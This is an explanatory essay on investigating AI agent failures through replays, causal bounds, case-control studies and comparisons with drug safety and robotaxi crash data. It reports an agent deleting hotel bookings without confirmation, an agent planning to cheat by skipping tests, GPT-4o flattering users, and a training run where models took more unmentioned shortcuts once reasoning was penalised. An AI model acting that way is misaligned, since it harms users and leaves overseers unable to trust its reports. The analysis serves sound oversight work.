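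Restoring an agent's surroundings is harder than it may seem. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the agents' recorded commands without the language model, so its randomness could not affect the results. With the settings declared for the original runs, they reproduced the printed outputs, database changes and test results in 42 cases. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, they reproduced all three in 68. Most of the difference was harmless, since the gap shrank from 26 cases to four when they compared only the databases and test results.

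Two replays can also pass every check and still differ in a way that matters later. In one of Liu and Lu's cases, the agent had logged in 20 times. One reconstruction issued 20 different login tokens, the codes that prove a user has logged in, while another issued the same token each time. Both matched the original outputs, database changes and test result. Liu and Lu then logged the agent out and tried to use its first token. The token still worked in the reconstruction with 20 tokens, but not in the one with a single token, where logging out had cancelled it. An investigator who changed the agent's behaviour at that point might therefore get a result caused by the reconstruction rather than by her change.

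Suppose the investigator replays the hotel incident 200 times from the saved version, and the agent deletes the bookings in 60 of the replays. The failure was then neither a fluke nor inevitable. If the agent had not deleted anything in any replay, the investigator would have had to consider that the deletion was very rare, or that her replays lacked something present on Monday.

### Changing one thing at a time

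The investigator now restores the confirmation step, leaves everything else alone and runs another 200 replays. The agent deletes the bookings in six of them. She removes the step again, replaces the ambiguous request with a clear one, and gets 12 deletions in 200. Finally, she goes back to the original request, moves the tax note to the top of its file and gets 57 deletions in 200.

The restored confirmation step requires somebody to answer the agent's question, and the real manager can't answer it 200 times as they would have on Monday. A simulated manager who refuses every deletion would make the step look more effective than it would be in a busy hotel, where people sometimes click "yes" without reading. The investigator could instead measure how often the hotel's staff approve such requests by mistake, and have the simulated manager do so at the same rate.

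Rewording the request has a different problem, because a language model may respond to any change in wording. So she should also try a version that is just as ambiguous, such as "please clear the old bookings". If that prevents as many deletions as the clear request, the ambiguity probably didn't matter.

These results show how each change affects the rate of deletions. The hotel wants to know something slightly different, which is whether Monday's deletion would have happened anyway. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an event which did occur would not have occurred without the suspected cause. Let p₁ be the failure rate with the suspected cause present and p₀ the rate without it. When p₁ is at least as large as p₀, the probability of necessity (PN) lies within these bounds:

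(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

The bounds assume no confounding, meaning that nothing else that affects the failure differs systematically between the two groups of runs. The investigator can meet this condition because she decides which replays have the confirmation step and keeps everything else the same. For that step, p₁ is 0.30 and p₀ is 0.03, so the lower bound is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9 and the upper bound is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1.

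| Version replayed (constructed figures) | Deletions in 200 replays | Probability that the original fault was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 (30%) | |
| Confirmation step restored | 6 (3%) | 0.9 to 1 |
| Request reworded | 12 (6%) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Tax note moved | 57 (28.5%) | 0.05 to 1 |

Even with perfectly accurate failure rates, she would get a range and not a single number, because she cannot run the same episode both with and without the step. Suppose that 60 of 200 episodes ended in deletion without the step, and that six of the same 200 would have ended in deletion with it. If all six were among the 60, the step would have prevented 54 of the 60 deletions, or 0.9. If all six were among the 140 that had gone well, the step would have prevented all 60 deletions but caused six new ones. The step could cause a deletion if the agent proposed it only because a person would check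 it, and the person approved it by mistake. If the investigator can rule out such cases, the probability that the step would have prevented a given deletion is exactly 0.9.

The estimates also have sampling error, because she ran only 200 replays of each version. A standard 95 per cent interval for the lower bound is about 0.77 to 0.96 for the confirmation step and 0.64 to 0.89 for the wording, but both results are still strong evidence.

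With the tax note moved, there were three fewer deletions in 200, which could easily be chance, so she has no good evidence that the note's position mattered. But the upper bound is 1, so she can't rule out from the failure rates alone that it mattered on Monday. Moving the note might have prevented many of the original deletions while causing almost as many others. That seems unlikely for a note about keeping records, but that is a judgement about how the agent works and doesn't follow from the counts.

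Courts have faced the same question, such as when deciding whether a chemical caused a particular person's illness. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required evidence that the exposure more than doubled the risk. If there is no confounding, a risk that more than doubles means the person probably would not have become ill without the exposure. Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative because that probability can exceed one half even when the exposure less than doubles the risk.

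### Why there may be no single root cause

The lower bounds are 0.9 for the missing confirmation step and 0.8 for the wording. They can add up to more than 1 because both faults can be necessary for the same deletion, so they shouldn't be read as shares of the blame. If the missing step was necessary in at least 90 per cent of the deletions and the wording in at least 80 per cent, then both were necessary in at least 70 per cent. In those cases, fixing either fault would have prevented the deletion, and there is no fact about which one was "the" root cause.

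An investigator can still divide the blame by convention. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, replays individual steps of a failed run to see how each changes the chance of failure. Where steps interact, he uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. Suppose the hotel's agent never deletes the bookings once both faults are fixed. Fixing the confirmation step first lowers the deletion rate by 27 percentage points, and fixing it second lowers the rate by six, for an average of 16.5. The average for the wording is 13.5. The confirmation step would get 55 per cent of the blame and the wording 45 per cent. A manager might conclude from these shares that rewording the request would prevent fewer than half of the deletions, when by itself it would prevent about 80 per cent.

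Changing one thing at a time can also miss the cause if either of two faults would have produced the failure by itself, because fixing one leaves the other in place. When no single change makes a difference, the investigator should try changing suspected causes in pairs.

Failures that develop over many steps raise the same difficulty. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would repair the run. Their score accepts either step as the answer because it measures whether a correction works. They acknowledge that explaining why agents fail would also require finding where the mistake began.

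### How three AI companies explained their failures

AI companies have published explanations of their own failures based on very different comparisons. The weakest of the three considered here is OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI suspected a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company wrote only that together they "may have played a part".

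OpenAI could compare the updated model with the one before it. That comparison gives strong evidence that the update caused the incident, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. To separate the effects of three changes properly, a company would have to train and test eight versions of the model, one for every combination of changes included or left out. OpenAI's explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, and the company was right to word it cautiously.

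Google had a more informative comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

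Training changes many things about a model, so comparing the start and end of one run would not show that the penalty was responsible. But Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and in that run the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts, because the quoted comparison covers only the wording of the reasoning. Two runs can also differ by chance, so several runs of each kind would give stronger evidence.

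Anthropic had the most direct evidence. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, it explained why its model Claude had been giving some users worse answers since August. It found three faults in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of use, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third involved a bug in the software that prepares the model's code for a particular type of chip. Engineers isolated that bug in a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor but not on the chip.

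That experiment changes only one element, so it firmly establishes the fault. It doesn't show which answers the fault made worse, because Claude also makes mistakes when the servers are working properly. The three faults also overlapped in time and produced different symptoms, which made them harder to diagnose. An investigator who insisted on a single root cause would have found the complaints contradictory.

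### Finding the cause from logs alone

Many investigators have a log but no way to replay the incident. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and language models could find the decisive mistake from the log alone. They collected failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures with the agent responsible and the step at which it went wrong. They were initially unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and settled these through discussion.

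Zhang and colleagues define a decisive mistake as one whose correction would have turned failure into success. When a run contained several, they chose the earliest, so each failure has a single decisive mistake only by convention. The experts also judged the effect of each correction without testing it.

Language models did badly on this test. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the step only 14.2 per cent. On the longest logs, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero. The models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, all well behind current systems.

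More recent scores on such tests need careful reading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, note that some researchers consider the idea of a single correct step ill-posed. Canale and Soulis report that Naagarajan and Streif also found that always naming the last step would be right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing collections of failures. A model could therefore score highly on these collections without understanding any of the failures.

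Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by testing each diagnosis. They gave 13 recent models the full log of a failed run, asked each for one replacement action, and let the original agent continue from there. They measured the gain as the success rate of these runs minus that of unchanged replays from the same step. Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, 51.3 percentage points, though none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. When they forced one of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, to correct the last step every time, its score fell by 17 points.

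So current models can often use a log to find a correction that works, at least in one simulated shop. But following a convincing diagnosis can also make an agent do worse. In one case, the agent succeeded in three of five unchanged replays and in none of the five that used a model's advice. Diagnoses can also change from one attempt to the next. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna about the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74 per cent of them. The hotel's investigator could reasonably ask a model for possible causes that she had not thought of, and then test them by replay.

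### What the agent wrote about its reasons

Suppose that the agent's written reasoning includes the sentence "The manager wants these bookings gone permanently." This appears to explain why the agent acted, and it may well be useful. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning plainly showed that it planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests. But they warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrived at its action.

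The investigator can test the sentence as another possible cause. She can restore the run to the point just after the agent wrote it, change "gone permanently" to "out of the way", and let the agent continue, repeating this several times. If the agent deletes the bookings just as often as with the original wording, the sentence probably didn't cause the deletions. Asking the agent afterwards why it deleted them is less useful, because it usually has little more information than anyone else who reads the log.

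The absence of a reason from a model's stated reasoning is even weaker evidence, since the model in Google's training run left more of its shortcuts unmentioned as training went on. An investigator who finds no mention of a shortcut should therefore ask the developer whether it penalised such reasoning during training. If it did, the missing mention is very weak evidence that the model didn't take the shortcut.

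### When the original system or its surroundings are gone

If the supplier has retired the model, the investigator can still replay its recorded actions, much as Liu and Lu did with runs from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the hotel case, this would show whether the original delete command would have triggered the confirmation step. It would not show what the agent would have done after a refusal; it might have looked for another way to delete the bookings. She could run the supplier's new model instead, but even if that model understood "clear" correctly, the old one might not have.

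The model can also change during the investigation. Canale and Soulis note that models that companies serve over the internet change over time, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a fixed copy. A hotel that rents its model should therefore run its replays quickly and check every few days that the unchanged version still fails about as often as it did at first.

Outside investigators may also need access that a company is reluctant to give. Ezell and colleagues suggest that, for severe incidents, companies could let investigators work with the original version of the system on company premises or through a secure connection. When several agents work together, even the company may be unable to reconstruct what happened because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the agents' memory systems may not support tracing.

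When the investigator can't replay something, she has to look for a "smoking gun" among the surviving traces. For example, if the agent had searched for an archive command before deleting the bookings, that would suggest it understood the request but failed to find a way to carry it out. But such a trace doesn't give her a failure rate, so she can't calculate a probability of necessity.

### Reporting the remaining uncertainty

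The investigator's report on the hotel should give the counts from the replays so that readers can judge the strength of the evidence. It should name both the missing confirmation step and the ambiguous wording as causes, and say that fixing either would probably have prevented the deletion. She should describe how the simulated manager behaved, because a more careless one would have approved more deletions. She should also list the possible causes she could not test, such as the agent's training, and explain why.

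The manager, the engineer and the supplier each have reason to prefer a different answer about the cause. If the investigator saves the agent, the database and her altered versions along with the report, any of these people can repeat her replays or try a change she did not consider.

Her finding would still apply only to this agent doing this task with this model. It would justify restoring the hotel's confirmation step, but to find out how much such steps protect other companies, she would have to compare many agents that have them with many that don't.

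## Comparing failures with ordinary operation

The company that supplied the hotel's agent has other customers, some of whom have also removed the confirmation step. In one year it receives 100 reports of agents wrongly deleting records, and in 80 of them the agent had no confirmation step. To tell whether removing the step is dangerous, the supplier also needs to know how many of the uneventful runs lacked it.

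### What 80 per cent of incidents can mean

If customers ran the agent 100,000 times that year, the same 100 reports would fit every row of this table.

| Share of all runs without the step | Failures without the step | Failures with the step | Risk without the step, relative to risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 in 50,000 (1.6 per 1,000) | 20 in 50,000 (0.4 per 1,000) | 4 |
| 80% | 80 in 80,000 (1 per 1,000) | 20 in 20,000 (1 per 1,000) | 1 |
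| 90% | 80 in 90,000 (0.89 per 1,000) | 20 in 10,000 (2 per 1,000) | 0.44 |

In the first row, agents without the step are four times as likely to delete the wrong records. In the second they are no more likely to do so, and in the third they are less than half as likely. If s is the share of failures that have some feature and f is the share of all runs that have it, the relative risk is

RR = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [f / (1 − f)].

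We can estimate s from incident records, but estimating f requires records of ordinary operation. Adding more incidents would only make the estimate of s more precise.

The formula also shows why nobody should rank suspected causes by how often they appear in incidents. A feature found in only 30 per cent of incidents but 5 per cent of runs raises the risk about eightfold. It is therefore far more worrying than the missing confirmation step in any row of the table.

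When the feature is a safeguard, public records may not even provide s. In 390 of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected on AI agents, the sources contain no information on how the safeguards performed.

### Sampling ordinary runs

To estimate f, the supplier can check the 100 failures and a random sample of 400 runs instead of all 100,000. If 200 of the 400 lacked the confirmation step, the relative risk is about 4, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2.4 to 6.8. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study and use it for rare diseases because following a whole population until enough people fall ill would take too long.

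The sample must come from the same population of runs as the failures. If the supplier can sample only customers who agree to share their logs, and careful customers agree more readily, it will underestimate how many runs lack the confirmation step and so overestimate the danger of leaving it out. How failures are discovered also matters, as it does in public databases. When an agent has a confirmation step, an employee has clicked "yes" to the deletion and may prefer not to report it. The supplier would then miss failures that happened despite the step and overestimate how much the step protects.

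Even with perfect sampling, the comparison may be confounded. Suppose the step has no effect, and the agent fails in 10 of every 1,000 complicated jobs, such as merging two hotels' records, but in only 1 of every 1,000 simple ones. Customers with many complicated jobs find the step's questions annoying and remove it. If complicated jobs make up 80 per cent of runs without the step and 20 per cent of runs with it, the failure rates will be 8.2 and 2.8 per 1,000. Removing the step would seem to almost triple the risk, when the difference comes entirely from the mix of jobs.

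The supplier can correct this by comparing complicated jobs only with other complicated jobs, and simple jobs only with simple ones, if it has recorded which jobs were complicated. It should not also limit the comparison to runs in which a person looked at the deletion beforehand. The step works by making somebody look, so this limit would hide its benefit.

Some studies called "case-control" include no ordinary runs. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) discusses one by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched 2,100 accidents involving automated or partly automated vehicles with 35,113 accidents involving human drivers. They found that automated vehicles' accidents were 5.25 times more frequent at dawn or dusk. Both groups consist of accidents, so part of that figure could come from when the two kinds of vehicle were on the road. A study of whether dim light makes automated vehicles crash would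 also need a sample of their journeys without accidents.

### Comparing before and after a change

If the supplier restores the confirmation step for every customer on the same day, it can compare the failure rates before and after. The comparison assumes that nothing else affecting the failures or their reporting changed at about that time.

A change in AI models provides a partial example. In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on how often several of its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave such answers about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025. They estimate that the rate fell to 20 per cent in August and September, after GPT-5 replaced the older model, and to 8 per cent from October, after an update. This is decent evidence that the newer models handled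 those conversations better, but it does not show that fewer people came to harm.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimate that Americans had 4 million such conversations with all chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that chatbots gave undesired answers in 2.4 million and 4 million of them respectively, so the share fell from 60 to about 33 per cent. However, this fall comes entirely from the assumption that OpenAI's percentages apply to every company's chatbot. If ordinary conversations are easier than the difficult ones that OpenAI chose, both totals for undesired answers are also too high. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59 per cent probability to the conclusion that harm per conversation fell while use grew.

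A change in reporting rules can also coincide with a change to the system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In June 2025 it added a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe crashes, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. If a robotaxi company released new software that month, its reported crashes could have fallen even if the software made no difference.

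Companies also tend to change their systems after an unusually bad period. If the supplier restores the step after the worst month of the year, the next month will probably be better anyway, because the bad month was partly bad luck.

A group of customers whose agents did not change can help with all these problems. Suppose the failure rate falls from 10 to 4 per 1,000 runs among hotels that received the step, and from 10 to 7 among hotels that did not. The rate fell by 6 in the first group and by 3 in the second, so the supplier can attribute the difference of 3 to the step. This assumes that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the step, which is doubtful if the first group asked for it because its managers had become worried about deletions.

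### Letting chance decide who gets the change

The supplier can avoid that assumption by choosing at random which hotels receive the step. Hotels with complicated jobs, careless staff or worried managers will then tend to be split evenly between the two groups, even if the supplier doesn't know about these differences. If it can't serve every hotel at once, it can introduce the step in random order and, each week, compare the hotels that have it with those still waiting. Many companies already release software in stages, but they often start with their keenest customers, which brings the confounding back.

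Such trials need many runs when failures are rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 failure per 1,000 runs to 0.5, the supplier would need about 47,000 runs in each group. It would need about 47 million if failures were a thousand times rarer. It would need even more if it assigned whole hotels to a group, because runs at the same hotel resemble one another. A short trial may also overstate how well the step works, since staff who read every question in the first week may be clicking "yes" out of habit by the tenth.

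When failures are too rare or too harmful to study in real use, a company can run experiments on test tasks. An investigator who replays one failure with a single change is already running such an experiment on one episode. To support a general claim, the company needs many tasks and has to assume that the agent behaves on them much as it does in real work.

### How drug regulators test a suspicion

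Medicine has used these designs together for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to regulators. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe MedWatch, the American version, as a single system with different formats for different kinds of reporter, and suggest that AI incident reporting could work similarly. Specialists call a cluster of reports a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells users of its database that a report does not prove the drug caused the problem, and that nobody can calculate from the reports how often the problem occurs.

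Researchers confirmed one signal about RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus that American doctors began giving to babies in 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides inside the next part and blocks it. Some babies get this condition without the vaccine, so the cases could have been coincidental. Health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated.

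In 2001, after the manufacturer had withdrawn the vaccine, Murphy and colleagues published a case-control study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing 429 babies who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. About 17 per cent of the babies with intussusception and 13 per cent of the others had received the vaccine, which by itself would suggest only a modest increase in risk. But from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, the odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high as without the vaccine, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10 to 49. For AI, the study suggests that an analyst who suspects that a change of permissions caused failures should look separately at the runs soon after the change, because a strong short-lived effect can almost disappear in a yearly average.

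The signal about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, turned out differently. After reports of depression, hostility and suicidal thoughts among people taking it, the FDA gave the drug its most prominent warning in 2009. Confounding was an obvious possibility, since depression is more common among smokers and quitting nicotine can itself lower mood. To test whether the drug was responsible, Anthenelli and colleagues randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers to varenicline, another drug, a nicotine patch or a placebo, and published the results in *The Lancet* in 2016.

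Among people with no history of psychiatric illness, 1.3 per cent of those on varenicline had serious psychiatric symptoms, compared with 2.4 per cent of those on the placebo. Among people with such a history, the figures were 6.5 and 4.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA removed the warning that year. The trial made a large average effect on mental health very unlikely, though it did not rule out harm to some people.

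Both suspicions began with reports of people who fell ill after taking a medicine, and nobody could have told from the reports which one later studies would support. Most AI incident databases are at this first stage. They can supply signals, but no institution is yet responsible for routinely following them up with such studies.

### Automated driving, where the record includes mileage

Automated driving has the best public record of any use of AI, partly because one large operator publishes how far its cars drive. NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted its crash reports for distance driven or number of vehicles, since companies don't have to provide either. It also warns that several reports may describe the same crash and that companies must report before they have verified the details. A manufacturer may also report more crashes simply because its cars send back more data. In an earlier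 summary, NHTSA wrote that the total number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, used this data to cover 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Its benchmark for human drivers was based on police-reported crashes and state mileage figures, matched to the types of vehicle and road and the places in which Waymo operated. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the benchmark that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent interval: 87 to 99 per cent), and those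 that set off an airbag were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98 per cent).

A company's study of its own product needs checking, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has done a separate comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report very small incidents, whereas human drivers don't call the police about every scrape. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers first removed duplicates and events that did not qualify, which left 736 crashes. They then kept the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

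Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 68 per cent. With only 64 crashes, chance alone could put the reduction anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

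The judgements about which crashes to keep are the weakest part of the comparison, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 139 crashes that were serious enough to count. Human drivers also fail to report about half of their crashes, which makes the human rate look lower than it is. More fundamentally, the IIHS study and the one by Waymo's researchers are not fully independent, because both depend on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports.

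Time of day can confound comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers. People crash more at night, especially at weekends, and Waymo's robotaxis may do a larger share of their driving then than ordinary motorists do. If so, the human average over all hours would be too strict a benchmark for Waymo. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore used a new source of mileage data to build separate human benchmarks for different hours and days.

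These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less often per mile than human drivers in the places they served. They do not identify what makes a Waymo car crash, or which of its features makes it safer. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo had 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile, which could be due to its sensors, its cautious driving, or the absence of drunk or sleepy drivers. Finding out whether rain makes its cars crash would require comparing their crashes per mile on wet and dry roads. NHTSA's reports record the condition of the road surface, but only for journeys that ended in a crash. An analyst who found that 80 per cent of the crashes happened on dry roads would have the same problem the hotel's supplier had at first, because the reports don't show what share of all miles were driven on dry roads.

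In an April 2026 letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. That would make it possible to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, most of which don't publish their mileage. Answering the question about rain would still require mileage by weather.

Jang's method covers all the companies without needing their mileage. Vehicles that are on the road more are struck from behind more often, so the number of times they are struck can be used as a proxy for exposure. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, human-driven vehicles struck other vehicles as often as they were struck, while driverless ones struck others only 0.12 times for each time they were struck (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23). This comparison would be misleading if automated cars braked so abruptly that other drivers ran into them. Jang looked for signs of this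 and found that automated cars were, if anything, less often stationary than human-driven ones when hit from behind.

The same study found that driverless cars' crashes look milder partly because many of the cars are empty. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 per cent for human drivers. But about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside to injure. Among the occupied ones the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference. Jang adds that trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed, so this correction may introduce a smaller bias of its own.

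### An experiment on teams of AI agents

Companies increasingly assign tasks to teams of AI agents, and agents might behave less safely in a team than alone. Counting incidents that involve teams would not settle whether they do, because nobody knows what share of AI work teams do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility experimentally.

A single agent and a team of nine agents, all running on the same model, each worked on the same two jobs. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, so they could not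 meet both goals and had to choose how to balance them. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients the software would have treated. In the other job, a news recommender had to avoid misinformation while attracting as many views as possible.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models from Anthropic. On average, teams scored lower on safety than single agents in both jobs. Several obvious remedies did not reliably help, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for the system's safety, with authority to change anybody's code.

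The researchers decided which runs used a team, so the difference in safety scores is an effect of using a team, not of teams getting harder jobs. But a team has more agents, splits the job into parts, and has members who know less about one another's work. The basic comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

Srinivasan and colleagues think much of the gap between single agents and teams comes from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member attends to its own part and nobody looks after the whole. To test this, they had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tried out the finished software on real data, noticed harmful results and attempted a fix. In the sepsis job, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so the behaviours statistically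 accounted for 84 per cent of the original gap.

They acknowledge that this percentage does not show causation, because they assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours. For example, a cautious plan at the start of a run might lead to both more testing and safer software. One of their own results shows how such associations can mislead. Among runs with the same record of testing and fixing, those in which an agent noticed harm scored 18 points lower. This is probably because worse software gives an agent more harm to notice, rather than because noticing harm makes software worse.

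Hindsight may also have biased the labels, because the model that assigned them had access to each run's final score, much as Fischhoff's subjects knew how the war had ended. It had to support each label with a quotation, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the news job, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the difference, a share that was not statistically significant. So there is strong evidence that this kind of team did worse in these jobs, fairly good evidence that diffusion of responsibility contributed in the sepsis job, and much less evidence that it did in the news job.

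Srinivasan and colleagues did not test other companies' models, so the findings may not extend to them, or to work in which safety and profit conflict less sharply. They also tested teams on ten consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 clearly did worse than a single agent on these, but the differences were smaller for most of the other models.

### Whether a cause carries over to the next model

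Companies often replace a model before anyone has finished studying it, so a cause established for one model is useful mainly if it also holds for the next. Few incident records allow such a test, but Srinivasan and colleagues ran the same experiment on models of different generations. The table shows the average gain in safety score, in percentage points, when they replaced an ordinary team with a single agent or gave the team both a safety lead and a safety document.

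| Claude model | Sepsis: single agent | Sepsis: lead and document | News: single agent | News: lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 10.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 29.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 84.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The direction of the effect was much more consistent across models and jobs than its size. Single agents and teams with both remedies did better than teams without the remedies in all ten comparisons, though the smallest gains could be chance. But a company that had tested only Sonnet 4.6 on the sepsis job would have concluded that teams were about as safe as single agents, which was badly wrong for Opus 4.6. The company couldn't have relied on a trend in capability either, because Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest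 gap in the sepsis job and the smallest in the news job.

A remedy can also generalize less well across models than the problem it addresses. In the sepsis job, a safety lead without the document raised the score by 79 points for Mythos Preview and 16 for Sonnet 4.6, but made no difference for Opus 4.1.

Causes outside the model should usually last longer. An agent with an unnecessary password can delete a database whichever model it runs on, and a company without backups will lose its files. But the size of these effects depends on the model. The hotel's confirmation step would prevent little if a new model almost never tried to delete the wrong bookings, and it might matter more if a new model worked faster and deleted more.

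Driving software also changes, and an average over many miles can hide a change in its crash rate. Waymo's dashboard lists about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, nearly five times as many as the 2025 study covered. By the company's own count, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers would have had over the same distance, so the advantage seems to have lasted. But if the newest version of the software had driven 10 million of those miles and crashed twice as often as earlier versions, the overall crash rate would have risen by less than 4 per cent. Someone deciding whether to trust the newest version needs crash and mileage figures for that version alone.

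When the hotel's supplier adopts a new model, it should therefore repeat its experiment on the same test tasks, with and without the confirmation step. It can also keep a random share of hotels on the old model for a few weeks, to compare the two models over the same period and on the same kinds of job. If it knows how the old failures happened, it can first check whether the new model is prone to fail in the same way. For example, Srinivasan and colleagues' explanation implies that a team is at risk of failure when none of its agents tries out the finished software. A company can spend an afternoon measuring how often that happens with a new model, long before it has enough real failures to count.

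## Reading near misses and long periods without failure

The hotel's supplier might wait years for enough wrongly deleted records to test a suspected cause. Meanwhile, its logs contain many wrong deletions that the system proposed and an employee refused, and many thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong. The refused deletions are near misses, which may reveal a fault before it does damage. A long period without failure may show that a failure is rare, but people can easily draw the wrong conclusion from either kind of evidence.

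### How aviation collects near misses

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a narrow escape on the approach to an airport near Washington, and the airline told only its own staff. That December, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on the approach to the same airport, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the United incident as foreshadowing the accident.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded in 1975 by asking pilots and others to report such events. Many of them distrusted a programme run by the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over and started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes the names from each report and later destroys the original. Except for crimes and accidents, the FAA waives its penalty for a violation if the person reports it within ten days, did not commit it deliberately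 and has had no other violation in the previous five years.

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard explains why the system he directed collects data on incidents rather than accidents. Accidents are rare, pilots often die in them, and survivors who admit a mistake may face ruinous lawsuits. Lesser incidents are common, and the people involved usually survive and are willing to talk about them.

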